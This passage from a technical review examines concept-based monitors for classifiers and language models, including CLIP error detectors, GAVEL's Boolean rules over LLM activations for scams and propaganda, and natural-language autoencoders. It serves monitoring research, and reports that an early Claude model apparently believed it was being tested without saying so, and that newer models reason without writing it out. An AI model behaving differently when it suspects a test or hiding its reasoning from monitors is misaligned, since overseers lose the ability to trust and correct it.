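|---|---|---|
| PGD, limited change per pixel | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD, limited total change | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Mixture of the above | 63.1% | 84.7% |

The 9.7% is less alarming than it looks, because ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of those images correctly. The other results may somewhat overstate the monitor's performance. It was trained on examples of the same attacks it was tested on, and the researchers chose the threshold of 0.6 because it gave the highest detection accuracy.

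The results for ordinary errors are hard to interpret because the totals don't match the figures for individual classes. Hu and colleagues report that, across all ten classes, the monitor caught 16.3% of errors and passed 95.1% of correct answers. But it caught at least 50% of the errors in every class, and all of them for planes, cats and birds, so no average of those figures can be 16.3%. The 95.1% doesn't fit either, because only one class has a higher figure (birds, at 96.1%) and the lowest is 7.7% (horses and similar animals). Simple averages over the ten classes would be about 74% of errors caught and 72% of correct answers passed. Using a single pair of heatmaps for all classes might explain the totals, but Hu and colleagues do not describe one. Their introduction gives another figure, a detection accuracy of about 80% for both adversarial images and ordinary errors.

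The class figures also rest on very few images. A quarter of 163 errors is about 40, or four per class, so the 80% for trucks may mean four errors out of five. That leaves only about twelve errors per class for building the heatmap of wrong answers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that having so few errors made their heatmaps less precise.

At a classifier error rate of 3.3%, the monitor's precision would be about 10% based on the totals and about 8% based on the class averages, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be false alarms about correct answers.

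Hu and colleagues did not compare their monitor with softmax confidence, but their results allow a comparison with another simple monitor, which raises an alarm whenever CLIP and ResNet18 label an image differently. CLIP classified 98.79% of the test images correctly, including 145 of the 163 that ResNet18 got wrong. This simple monitor would therefore have caught at least 89% of ResNet18's errors, with only about 40 false alarms among more than 4,800 correct answers. Hu and colleagues mention this option but consider CLIP too computationally heavy to run on every input. Their own monitor needs little more than a matrix multiplication per image, but it seems to lose much of CLIP's ability to find errors.

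### Errors in the encoder and errors in the head

Hu and colleagues also used CLIP to trace ResNet18's errors to either its encoder or its head, the layer that turns the encoder's output vector into a label. They mapped that vector into CLIP's space and had CLIP classify it. If CLIP got the label right from the image itself but wrong from the mapped vector, they attributed the error to the encoder. If CLIP got both right, they attributed it to the head. Of the 145 errors they could check, they attributed 61 to the encoder and 84 to the head. For the PGD attack with limited change per pixel, they attributed 93% of the errors to the encoder.

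They tested this method by damaging ResNet18. When parts of the encoder had random weights, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When the head had random weights, it attributed 101 errors to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. But when they damaged only one late block of the encoder, the method wrongly attributed 3,064 of the 4,247 errors to the head.

The location of an error affects whether a concept check can find it. If the encoder represents a ship correctly but the head classifies it as a dog, the concepts contradict the answer. If the encoder is at fault, the concepts may be wrong in the same way as the answer. Hu and colleagues saw this in adversarial images that ResNet18 had mistaken for trucks. Most of the comparisons relevant to trucks held, including the kind an engineer would write into a rule. The images stood out because they gave erratic results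 on comparisons unrelated to trucks. An operator can see that "mane" scored higher than "beak" in an image classified as a truck, but that does little to explain the error.

### Ranking the concepts

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) introduces ORCA, which monitors CLIP itself and so needs no map between models. Each class has $K$ concepts, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel. CLIP scores an image against the concepts of all classes, and ORCA selects the $K$ highest-scoring concepts. CLIP's answer is probably right if these all belong to one class, and suspect if they come from several.

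In the simple version, the confidence in class $c$ is the share of the top $K$ concepts that belong to it:

$$g = \frac{|A_{\text{top-}K} \cap A_c|}{K}$$

Here $A_{\text{top-}K}$ is the set of the $K$ highest-scoring concepts and $A_c$ is the set of concepts for class $c$. The rank-aware version gives more weight to concepts near the top. The concept in position $i$ gets

$$w_i = \frac{\ln(K + 2 - i)}{\ln 2 + \ln 3 + \dots + \ln(K + 1)}$$

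and the confidence is the sum of the weights of the class's concepts. With $K = 4$, the weights are 0.34, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.14. Suppose the top four concepts are "four wheels" (car), "trailer" (truck), "windscreen" (car) and "headlights" (car). The simple version gives "car" a confidence of 0.75, and the rank-aware version gives it 0.71. If "trailer" had come first, the simple version would still give 0.75, but the rank-aware version would give 0.66. The monitor raises an alarm when the confidence falls below a threshold.

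The researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate concepts for the image collections with few classes, then picked the ten most distinctive for each class. For collections with more classes, they started from an existing list and kept the concepts that were most similar, on average, to each class's images.

They tested ORCA on three collections of everyday images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and two of satellite images (EuroSAT and RESISC45). They compared it with nine baselines, which combined three ways of classifying with CLIP and three confidence scores. The most informative comparisons are with softmax confidence. One baseline computes it from CLIP's similarity between the image and each class name, and another from the average similarity between the image and each class's concepts, so it uses concepts but no ranking.

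The table shows results for one version of CLIP (ViT-B/32). Each cell gives the AUROC, then the recall at a 5% false positive rate, which is the share of errors caught when 5% of correct answers trigger an alarm.

| Images | Softmax, class names | Softmax, averaged concepts | ORCA, simple | ORCA, rank-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 / 41% | 0.89 / 41% | 0.87 / 49% | 0.89 / 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 / 29% | 0.83 / 33% | 0.83 / 33% | 0.83 / 33% |
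| ImageNet | 0.79 / 27% | 0.81 / 29% | 0.81 / 31% | 0.81 / 28% |
| EuroSAT | 0.76 / 20% | 0.74 / 22% | 0.76 / 22% | 0.78 / 29% |
| RESISC45 | 0.78 / 20% | 0.77 / 18% | 0.78 / 14% | 0.78 / 23% |

In their abstract, Nguyen and colleagues highlight that ORCA reduces the share of undetected errors by 3.7 percentage points on ImageNet and 9.0 on EuroSAT, compared with softmax confidence from class names. The ImageNet result comes from the simple version of ORCA and the EuroSAT result from the rank-aware version. Neither version has the highest recall in every test, and the simple one does clearly worse than softmax on RESISC45. With ten concepts per class, the simple version's confidence can take only ten values, which leaves few possible thresholds.

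Most of the AUROC values hardly differ, but ORCA catches more of CLIP's high-confidence errors, especially on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT. If only 5% of correct answers may trigger an alarm, ORCA still misses more than half of all errors on CIFAR-10 and around 70% or more on the other datasets.

### What concepts add to the label's own confidence

ORCA changes CLIP's answers as well as monitoring them, so comparing it with class names is not quite a comparison of two monitors on the same model. It predicts the class with the most support among the top concepts, which raises accuracy on EuroSAT from 41% to 50%, so ORCA and softmax have different sets of errors to detect. On ImageNet, averaged concepts are a better comparison because they have the same accuracy as rank-aware ORCA, 63.2%. The two detect errors about equally well there, so the ranking seems to add almost nothing.

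It is also unclear whether the concepts' meanings matter. Nguyen and colleagues included a baseline that averages several phrasings of the class name without any concepts. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, its AUROC was about one percentage point lower than with averaged concepts, which suggests that the concepts help a little. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to concepts being more varied than rephrasings of one name, but other varied phrases might help just as much.

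Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) reported a similar result for classification in *Waffling around for Performance*. Adding descriptions written by GPT-3 to the class names, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", raised CLIP's average accuracy over eight image collections from 57.3% to 58.6%. Replacing the descriptions with random words and characters also gave 58.6%. The result does not carry over directly to ORCA, because they kept the class name in every phrase and measured accuracy, not the detection of errors. But it means that an improvement from adding descriptions isn't evidence that CLIP recognises the parts they describe. Schmalwasser and colleagues likewise found that random directions could classify images about as well as named concepts.

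Neither monitoring paper includes a control with meaningless concepts. For semantic heatmaps, one could replace the 18 concept vectors with random ones and repeat the test. If the monitor still caught as many errors, the concept names would not be contributing to detection.

Another way to test what concepts add is to combine them with softmax confidence and see whether the combination catches more. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, ran the same kind of test on black-box detectors that measure distances between activations. Comparing an image only with training images of the predicted class raised a detector's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the detector was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence, because the confidence already reflected most of the same information. Their best combination raised the AUROC for one classifier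 on altered and unusual ImageNet pictures only from 0.854 to 0.855, although classifiers with less reliable confidence gained more.

Semantic heatmaps could have the same problem, because they come from the same vector that ResNet18's head uses to choose the label. But Shin and Kim point out that softmax confidence reduces this vector to one number, discarding most of what it contains. Concept scores might recover some of that, but Hu and colleagues did not test the combination.

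Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, come closer to such a test. For each concept, they compute how often the classifier was wrong on training images that contained it:

$$\text{CFR}(\text{concept}) = \frac{\text{misclassified training images with the concept}}{\text{all training images with the concept}}$$

For a new image, they take the ten most similar concepts and pass their failure ratios to a logistic regression, along with softmax-based measures and a distance to the training images. This method does not check whether the concepts fit the classifier's answer. A concept can count against an image simply because the classifier often fails when the concept is present.

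The researchers designed the method to choose images for people to label before deployment. They grouped similar errors into distinct faults and counted how many each method found. When each method chose 500 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, theirs found about 405 faults, compared with about 370 for softmax confidence and 380 for the best baseline. The concept ratios and the distance had the largest weights in the regression, which suggests that the concepts contributed, but the weights alone don't show how many faults the method would have found without the concepts.

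Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also argue that semantic heatmaps would be too large for ImageNet. With 25 concepts for each of 1,000 classes, as in ORCA, each heatmap would have 625 million cells.

### Learned concepts and the evidence for explanations

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) replaces hand-picked concepts with the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations. A small neural network uses the 300 strongest of 49,152 features to predict whether CLIP's answer is wrong. The paper compares this monitor with ORCA on a mixture of ordinary errors, errors on corrupted images and errors caused by attacks. On ImageNet, rank-aware ORCA had an AUROC of 0.605, a black-box network that takes the image as input had 0.776, and the autoencoder monitor had 0.814. Part of the gap is because the autoencoder monitor was trained on the same kinds of corruption and attack, while ORCA needs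 no training on errors. The comparison did not include softmax confidence.

ORCA may also be less reliable on damaged images, because damage can reorder an image's concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tested three concept bottleneck models on severely corrupted ImageNet pictures and found that, on average, fewer than two of an image's top five concepts stayed in the top five. A monitor that relies on ranks could then raise an alarm even if the classifier's answer is still right.

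The autoencoder monitor has a higher AUROC, but the reasons for its alarms are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated each of 2,458 strong features. Those images shared a concept typical of one class for only 25.5% of the features. The criterion was strict, since a feature for a texture found in many classes would fail it. Still, an operator who looked up the features behind an alarm might find that many had no usable name. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) uses autoencoder features to predict when a model will outline a tumour wrongly, and computes how important each feature is to those predictions. These importance scores describe the monitor's general behaviour, so a doctor cannot use them to learn why it raised an alarm about a particular scan.

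*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) extends concept checks from single images to sequences. In the paper's example, a rover must eventually reach a traffic cone once it is on a path. CLIP scores each camera image for "on path" and "cone encountered", and a small automaton checks whether the order of events satisfies the requirement. The paper also proposes using semantic heatmaps to flag unsafe inputs at run time, but presents no measurements.

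There is much less evidence about the explanations than about the alarms. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate theirs with two misclassified ships. One was near a road, and "road vehicle" and "four wheels" scored highly. The other was a sailboat that looked like a plane against the sky. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test whether the concepts had caused the errors, or whether people could use the explanations to predict or fix other errors. Hu and colleagues damaged the network to test their method for locating errors, but they did not run a similar test on the concept comparisons behind individual alarms.

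Ma and colleagues tested whether changing the concepts would change the answer. CLIP had labelled an image of a truck as an automobile. When they set the features associated with "automobile" to zero and rebuilt CLIP's activations from the remaining features, CLIP gave the correct answer. They report this for only one image. Repeating it on many errors, with randomly chosen features as a control, would test whether the features named in an explanation caused the wrong answer.

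## Boolean rules over concepts inside language models

A monitor for an image classifier can check whether the concepts it detects fit the classifier's label. A language model's output has no such label, and whether it is harmful often depends on which concepts appear together. Taxes are a harmless topic, and a threat may belong to a scene in a thriller, but a model that threatens someone over unpaid taxes is probably running a scam. A Boolean rule can catch this by raising an alarm when "threaten" and "taxation" are both present.

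*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor from Boolean rules over concepts. The idea comes from computer security, where defenders have long shared written rules for recognising malicious files and network traffic. GAVEL detects concepts in the language model's activations rather than the text, in the hope of identifying what the model is doing however it words its answer.

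### How GAVEL detects its concepts

GAVEL has 23 concepts, which Rozenfeld and colleagues call cognitive elements. Seven are things the model tells the user to do, such as "click" or "send". Three are tasks, such as "create content" and "build trust". Six are behaviours, including "threaten" and "masquerade as human", and the other seven are topics, such as "taxation" and "payment tools".

GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts for each concept, such as threatening sentences for "threaten". The researchers first ran these texts through the monitored model and recorded its activations, but the activations were only weakly related to the concept. They got better results when they told the model to think about the concept while revising each text, and recorded its activations as it wrote.

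The monitor's performance depends heavily on which activations it uses. At each layer of a language model, attention brings information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) into the current one. For Mistral-7B, the researchers joined the attention outputs of a block of middle and later layers into one vector $r_t$ for each token $t$. When they used the hidden states of the same layers instead, average recall fell from 95.5% to 82.3%, and recall on racist content fell from 100% to 31%. The false positive rate on ordinary conversations rose from 1% to 20%.

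The concept detector $g$ is a small recurrent network, which reads the vectors in order, five tokens at a time, and carries a memory from each token to the next. It gives every token 23 probabilities:

$$\hat{y}_t = g(r_t) \in [0,1]^{23}$$

The concept scores don't have to add up to 1, so one token can show several concepts. But in training, each text counts as an example of only one concept. If a sentence in the "threaten" set mentions a tax debt, the detector is trained to treat "taxation" as absent. Even so, 54% of the malicious conversations it caught contained tokens with more than one active concept.

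The instruction used in training always names the concept, so the detector may partly learn to detect the topic of threats, whether or not the model is making a threat. Explaining how to recognise a threatening phone call could produce activations similar to those for making one.

### One rule through a conversation

GAVEL turns the probabilities into a presence vector $s_t$, with one entry per concept. The entry is 1 if the concept's probability has exceeded its threshold $\theta_c$ at any token in a window $W_t$ of recent tokens:

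$$s_t[c] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_i[c] > \theta_c \text{ for some } i \in W_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A rule combines these entries with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for tax scams is

$$\text{threaten} \wedge \text{taxation}$$

In an invented conversation, a model poses as a tax official. Both thresholds are 0.5, and the table gives the highest probability in each passage.

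| What the model writes | Threaten | Taxation | Presence vector | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A greeting and an offer of help | 0.03 | 0.08 | (0, 0) | no |
| A claim that last year's tax return contains an error | 0.06 | 0.94 | (0, 1) | no |
| A request for a date of birth | 0.04 | 0.31 | (0, 1) | no |
| A warning that police will come unless the person pays today | 0.91 | 0.42 | (1, 1) | yes |

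The last passage does not mention tax clearly enough to cross the threshold, but "taxation" still counts as present from the second passage. An operator can see which rule fired and which words triggered each half. The system can then stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared one, or alter its activations to change its behaviour, but Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only the detection.

In the experiments, the window usually covered the whole conversation, so the presence vector could only gain 1s. None of the nine rules uses NOT, so with such a window an alarm never clears. If a user gets help with a villain's threats in a thriller and an hour later asks the same model about tax deductions, the presence vector will be (1, 1), as in the scam, and the monitor will raise a false alarm. A shorter window would avoid this but might miss a scam that develops slowly.

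Long conversations also give the detector more chances to make a mistake. If a concept wrongly crosses its threshold in one of every 1,000 five-token segments, it will do so at least once in about 18% of conversations with 200 segments. A rule that requires two such concepts will fire falsely in only about 3% of them if the concepts' mistakes are independent. Requiring concepts to occur together therefore reduces false alarms from an imperfect detector, provided the concepts do not tend to be wrong together. That may not hold for this rule, because the definition of "threaten" includes threats of legal or tax consequences. An honest explanation of the penalties for filing late might trigger both halves of the rule.

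For settings where a yes or no is too coarse, GAVEL also gives each rule a continuous score, the geometric mean of its concepts' probabilities. For a rule $R$ that requires $k$ concepts,

$$S_R = \left(\prod_{c \in R} P(c)\right)^{1/k}$$

The score uses each concept's highest probability so far. In the invented conversation, it is $\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94} \approx 0.24$ before the warning about the police and $\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.94} \approx 0.92$ after it. The geometric mean stays low as long as any required concept is missing, whereas an ordinary average would already have been 0.50 before the warning.

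### Nine kinds of misuse

The main test covers nine kinds of misuse. For each, GPT-4.1 generated 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on related topics. For example, the harmless set for racism contains questions about the culture and history of ethnic groups. Fifty of the harmful conversations for each kind of misuse were used to set thresholds.

Rozenfeld and colleagues compared GAVEL with other safeguards on Mistral-7B. The most relevant is a black-box classifier that uses the same kind of activations as GAVEL but predicts the type of misuse directly. Another is Llama Guard 4, a Meta model that classifies the text as safe or unsafe. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that raise no alarm.

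| Misuse | GAVEL's rule | GAVEL | Activation classifier | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| SQL injection (database attacks) | write SQL query AND incorrect SQL syntax | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Feeding delusions | conspiratorial AND (engage emotionally OR masquerade as human OR sycophantic) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
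| Anti-LGBTQ content | create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Election propaganda | create content AND electoral politics | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Racist content | create content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Tax scam | threaten AND taxation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Romance scam | engage emotionally AND (any directive OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR masquerade as human) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
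| Online shopping scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any directive | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Average | | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The average AUROC is 0.99 for GAVEL, 0.97 for the activation classifier and 0.87 for Llama Guard 4. The Llama Guard figure is probably too low. On conversations that feed delusions, Llama Guard's reported AUROC is 0.62, but its balanced accuracy of 0.86 and false positive rate of 0.01 imply a recall of about 0.73. Those rates require an AUROC of at least 0.72.

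GAVEL's lead over the activation classifier comes almost entirely from phishing and election propaganda. On the other seven kinds of misuse, both have an average balanced accuracy of about 0.96. The classifier's problem on phishing was false alarms, which it raised on 35% of the related harmless conversations. On elections, its bigger problem was missing 38% of the harmful conversations, though it also flagged 12% of the harmless ones.

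The classifier's false alarms may come from its training set, which had 9,000 harmful conversations and no harmless ones. It had no examples from which to learn the difference between propaganda and a question about how elections work. GAVEL's detector was also trained without harmless conversations, but a person had written that difference into the rule. A classifier trained on harmful conversations and closely related harmless ones would be a stronger baseline. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested another black-box method, Legilimens, which was trained partly on harmless examples, and it still flagged 70% of the related harmless conversations. But Legilimens ran on a different model, Llama 2, and it flagged almost no ordinary conversations, so its harmless training examples may have been too unlike the closely related ones.

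On tax scams, GAVEL did worse than both rivals because it missed about 14% of them. Judging from the rule, a possible reason is that a scammer may be friendly and never make a threat. In one of the researchers' examples, a passage from a tax scam shows "build trust", "taxation" and "personal information". An engineer could quickly add that combination to the rule, but it also describes an honest tax assistant asking for the details it needs. A readable rule lets engineers see this tradeoff between missing scams and flagging honest assistants, but doesn't make it easier to resolve.

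GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds that Mistral-7B took to generate each token, an increase of less than 1%. The training texts and rules can be reused for other models, though each model needs its own detector. Rozenfeld and colleagues reused them for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small for a language model today. Detectors trained on English texts worked about as well on Spanish and Mandarin conversations, with a recall of at least 86% on the four kinds of misuse tested.

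### Are the rules right?

The same researchers chose the kinds of misuse, wrote the rules and had a language model generate the test conversations, so the rules may fit these conversations better than they would fit real ones. For example, the rule for election propaganda fires when the model creates content about electoral politics, whether or not it is propaganda. Read literally, it covers a school essay on proportional representation. The phishing rule likewise covers a charity newsletter with a button to click, and the SQL rule covers a student's attempt to repair a broken query.

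A comparison with GPT-4 supports this worry. GPT-4 read the conversations as text, once with the definitions behind GAVEL's rules and once without. It flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations with the definitions and none without them, while GAVEL flagged 1%. GAVEL's "create content" detector may respond to something narrower than its name suggests, which would reduce false alarms in this test but make the written rule a misleading description of what the monitor does.

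Ordinary conversations are a better guide to false alarms in use. The researchers ran GAVEL on 1,000 of them from two collections, UltraChat and DialogSum. It flagged 0.8% of the DialogSum conversations but 8.8% of those from UltraChat, where the activation classifier flagged 3%. Four of the nine rules include "create content", and people often ask chatbots to write things, so those rules may often be partly satisfied. Running many rules at once also raises the overall false positive rate. If nine rules each had an independent false positive rate of 1%, at least one would fire in 8.6% of conversations.

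Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations involve one of the nine kinds of misuse and the rest are like those in UltraChat. GAVEL would catch about 94 of the harmful conversations and raise about 870 false alarms, so about one alarm in ten would be real. The activation classifier would catch about 91 and raise about 300 false alarms, so almost one alarm in four would be real. GAVEL would therefore be less precise here, even though it had the higher balanced accuracy in the main test.

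Some of GAVEL's results vary between experiments. Its false positive rate on harmless conversations related to shopping scams is 0% in the main comparison, 4% in the comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the test of which activations to use. An engineer who wanted to use the monitor would have to measure the rate on their own traffic.

The best evidence for reading activations comes from a case where the text looks innocent. Rozenfeld and colleagues instructed a model to promote a medical service while pretending to give neutral advice. Their rule required healthcare, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role-playing. GAVEL caught 73% of these conversations with a 1% false positive rate, while GPT-4 caught 24% with no false positives. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might catch more from the same text. When people deliberately disguised harmful conversations,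 GAVEL's recall mostly stayed above 85% while GPT-4's often fell sharply, but attacks aimed at GAVEL's own concepts remain untested.

The medical rule also shows that a new rule can require retraining. Healthcare, promotion, deception and role-playing are not among the 23 concepts, so the detector had to learn each one from new training texts. Rozenfeld and colleagues offer a tool that uses language models to write the concepts, texts and rules from a description. On samples from existing collections of harmful text, the resulting monitors had a recall of 76% for phishing, 97% for political risk, and 91% and 98% for two kinds of hate speech. The researchers give no false positive rates for these tests, and a monitor can have high recall because it flags too much.

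### Rules over features that nobody chose

GAVEL chose its concepts first and then trained a detector to find them. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) instead started from the features of a sparse autoencoder and looked for ones that might be useful in rules. It trained the autoencoder on activations from the attention step in the first block of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, recorded while the model processed 1,500 harmful prompts.

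Most of the 8,192 features were almost never active, which left 473. Of these, 339 responded mainly to punctuation, common words or stock phrases. One responded to the word "here" in an opening the researchers had added to every prompt. The remaining 134 responded to meaningful words, such as terms about crime and the police. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to help sort the features and group the prompts that activated them by category of harm.

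All 134 features responded strongly to several categories, so none of them could stand for a single kind of harm in the way that "taxation" stands for a topic. Aswal and Hudelot therefore mostly used rules that count features. Their best one raises an alarm if at least eight features fire on the same token. With $\phi_r(t) = 1$ when feature $r$ exceeds its threshold at token $t$, and 0 otherwise, the rule is

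$$\text{for some token } t: \quad \sum_{r} \phi_r(t) \geq 8$$

They tested the rules on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, and chose thresholds that gave the largest difference between recall and the false positive rate.

| Rule or safeguard | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 134 features fire somewhere in the prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Any feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 firings in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
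| At least 8 features fire on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 39.2% | 0% |
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |

The rule with eight features on one token does clearly better than Llama Guard 3 on the researchers' measure, but it would block more than a fifth of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 100 were harmful, fewer than 4% of the prompts it blocked would be harmful. Llama Guard catches half as many harmful prompts as the rule does, but blocks none of the 250 harmless ones. A fair ranking would compare their recall at the same false positive rate.

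The weak results may have several causes. The autoencoder was trained only on harmful prompts, so a feature for crime and the police can appear often in that set without distinguishing a burglar's question from a crime novelist's. Aswal and Hudelot chose the first block because early layers are known to represent simple features, but Rozenfeld and colleagues got their best results from middle and later layers. The two groups used different models and detectors, so their results don't show how much the layer matters.

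The explanations are also much weaker than GAVEL's. An operator can see the word on which eight features fired, but the features are linked to many kinds of harm, and the operator cannot tell from the rule why eight should be enough. Although the rule is Boolean in form, a person could hardly check it by reading it.

### Concept layers with learned weights

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a text classifier that is a concept bottleneck model built on a pretrained language model. Its decision layer is a linear layer that learns how much each concept should count, instead of using written rules. A penalty keeps most of the layer's weights at zero, so only a few concepts matter to each class.

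ChatGPT supplied the concepts by listing properties typical of each class, including 208 for a collection of film reviews. To label the training texts, the researchers used a separate model that turns texts and concepts into vectors and measures how similar they are. This took about 1.6 hours on collections of 560,000 texts, while a language model needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts.

They then corrected the labels by setting a concept's score to zero if the concept came from ChatGPT's list for one class and the text belonged to another. They also set negative scores to zero. The table shows the share of test texts classified correctly.

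| Texts | Concept model, uncorrected labels | Concept model, corrected labels | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics (AG News) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With the correction, the concept model is about as accurate as the black-box one. But the correction uses the correct class to decide which concepts are present. If a positive restaurant review complains that the wine was overpriced, the correction sets the label for "overpriced" to zero, because that concept comes from the list for negative reviews. The concept layer learns from such labels that "overpriced" means something like "overpriced, in a negative review". Some of the recovered accuracy may come from this leakage rather than from better recognition of the concepts.

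Sun and colleagues also asked people to rate how well each concept fitted its highest-scoring texts, and how good the resulting explanations were. Their models received ratings about 1.5 times as high as those for earlier methods. Because the ratings of single concepts cover only the highest-scoring texts, they would not show that a model fails to detect a concept like "overpriced" in positive reviews.

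Sun and colleagues also applied concepts to safety by building a chatbot with a concept layer inside it. The chatbot can detect toxic queries, and a user can change a concept's activation to steer the answer. GAVEL works alongside an already trained model, and its concept scores affect the text only if a rule fires. The chatbot uses its concepts to produce the text, so a developer can trace a harmful word back to the concepts behind it, but must retrain the model to include them.

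### Translating activations into free text

All these monitors have a fixed list of concepts, and harms that no rule describes can pass unnoticed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without a list. They train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector $h$ in ordinary text $z$, and a second, shortened copy to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt vector:

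$$\| h - \text{AR}(z) \|^2$$

Here AR is the second copy, which rebuilds the vector. It cannot restore anything in $h$ that the description leaves out, so training favours informative descriptions. The formula does not require these descriptions to make sense to people. To keep them readable, the researchers start by training the first copy on summaries of text and then penalise it for drifting too far. The finished systems recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

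The descriptions can reveal things nobody thought to look for. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. None of the 23 concepts in GAVEL covers this behaviour.

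In other cases, the descriptions suggested that Claude believed it was being tested, although Claude did not say so. Nobody can check a model's beliefs directly, so the researchers checked whether these descriptions were more common when Claude had more reason to suspect a test. They appeared more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

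Some descriptions contain false claims. Given a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. These rules of thumb help an investigator who has time to read the descriptions, but an automatic alarm needs another model to judge which claims are true. Generating paragraphs of text with a full copy of the monitored model is also slow compared with GAVEL's fifth of a millisecond per token.

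The researchers tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. Claude was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude switched to the new rhyme about half the time. None of the tests of GAVEL's rules changes a concept in this way to see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

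Interest in such tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

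Companies already use simpler monitors on activations. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes probes that Anthropic uses to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and probes that Google DeepMind uses to detect cyberattacks. These seem closer to the black-box classifier in the GAVEL comparison than to GAVEL itself, because they score a whole type of misuse without breaking it into parts.

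OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews cases, two further stages of automated investigation and a human response. Here, a false alarm from the first layer leads to another review and need not interrupt anyone. GAVEL's 8.8% false alarm rate would be easier to accept in such a system than in a monitor that blocks answers, and the rule that fired would give the reviewer specific words to check.

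## Abstaining and asking a clinician to confirm a concept in medical images

The monitors described so far produce a verdict on every case without human help. In medicine, a clinician is usually available to help, so a system that examines images of skin lesions can answer when it is confident and leave the other images to a dermatologist. This approach is called selective prediction. Each time the system abstains, the dermatologist normally has to read the whole image from scratch, which takes time.

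*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) describes a system built on a concept bottleneck model that abstains when it is unsure. The system picks the concept that would help most, such as "irregular vessels", asks a person only whether that concept is present, and then recomputes the answer.

The concept detector gives each concept a probability, and the decision layer turns these into a probability $\bar{y}$ that the lesion is, say, a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer). A gate compares $\bar{y}$ with a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 0.5:

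$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} \text{no melanoma} & \text{if } \bar{y} < \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } \tau \leq \bar{y} \leq 1-\tau \\ \text{melanoma} & \text{if } \bar{y} > 1-\tau \end{cases}$$

A larger $\tau$ narrows the middle band, so the system answers more often but accepts less certain answers.

### What the accuracy guarantee requires

The gate is useful only if the probabilities can be taken at face value. A probability $\bar{y}$ for a label $y$ is calibrated if

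$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid \bar{y} = t) = t \quad \text{for all } t \in [0,1]$$

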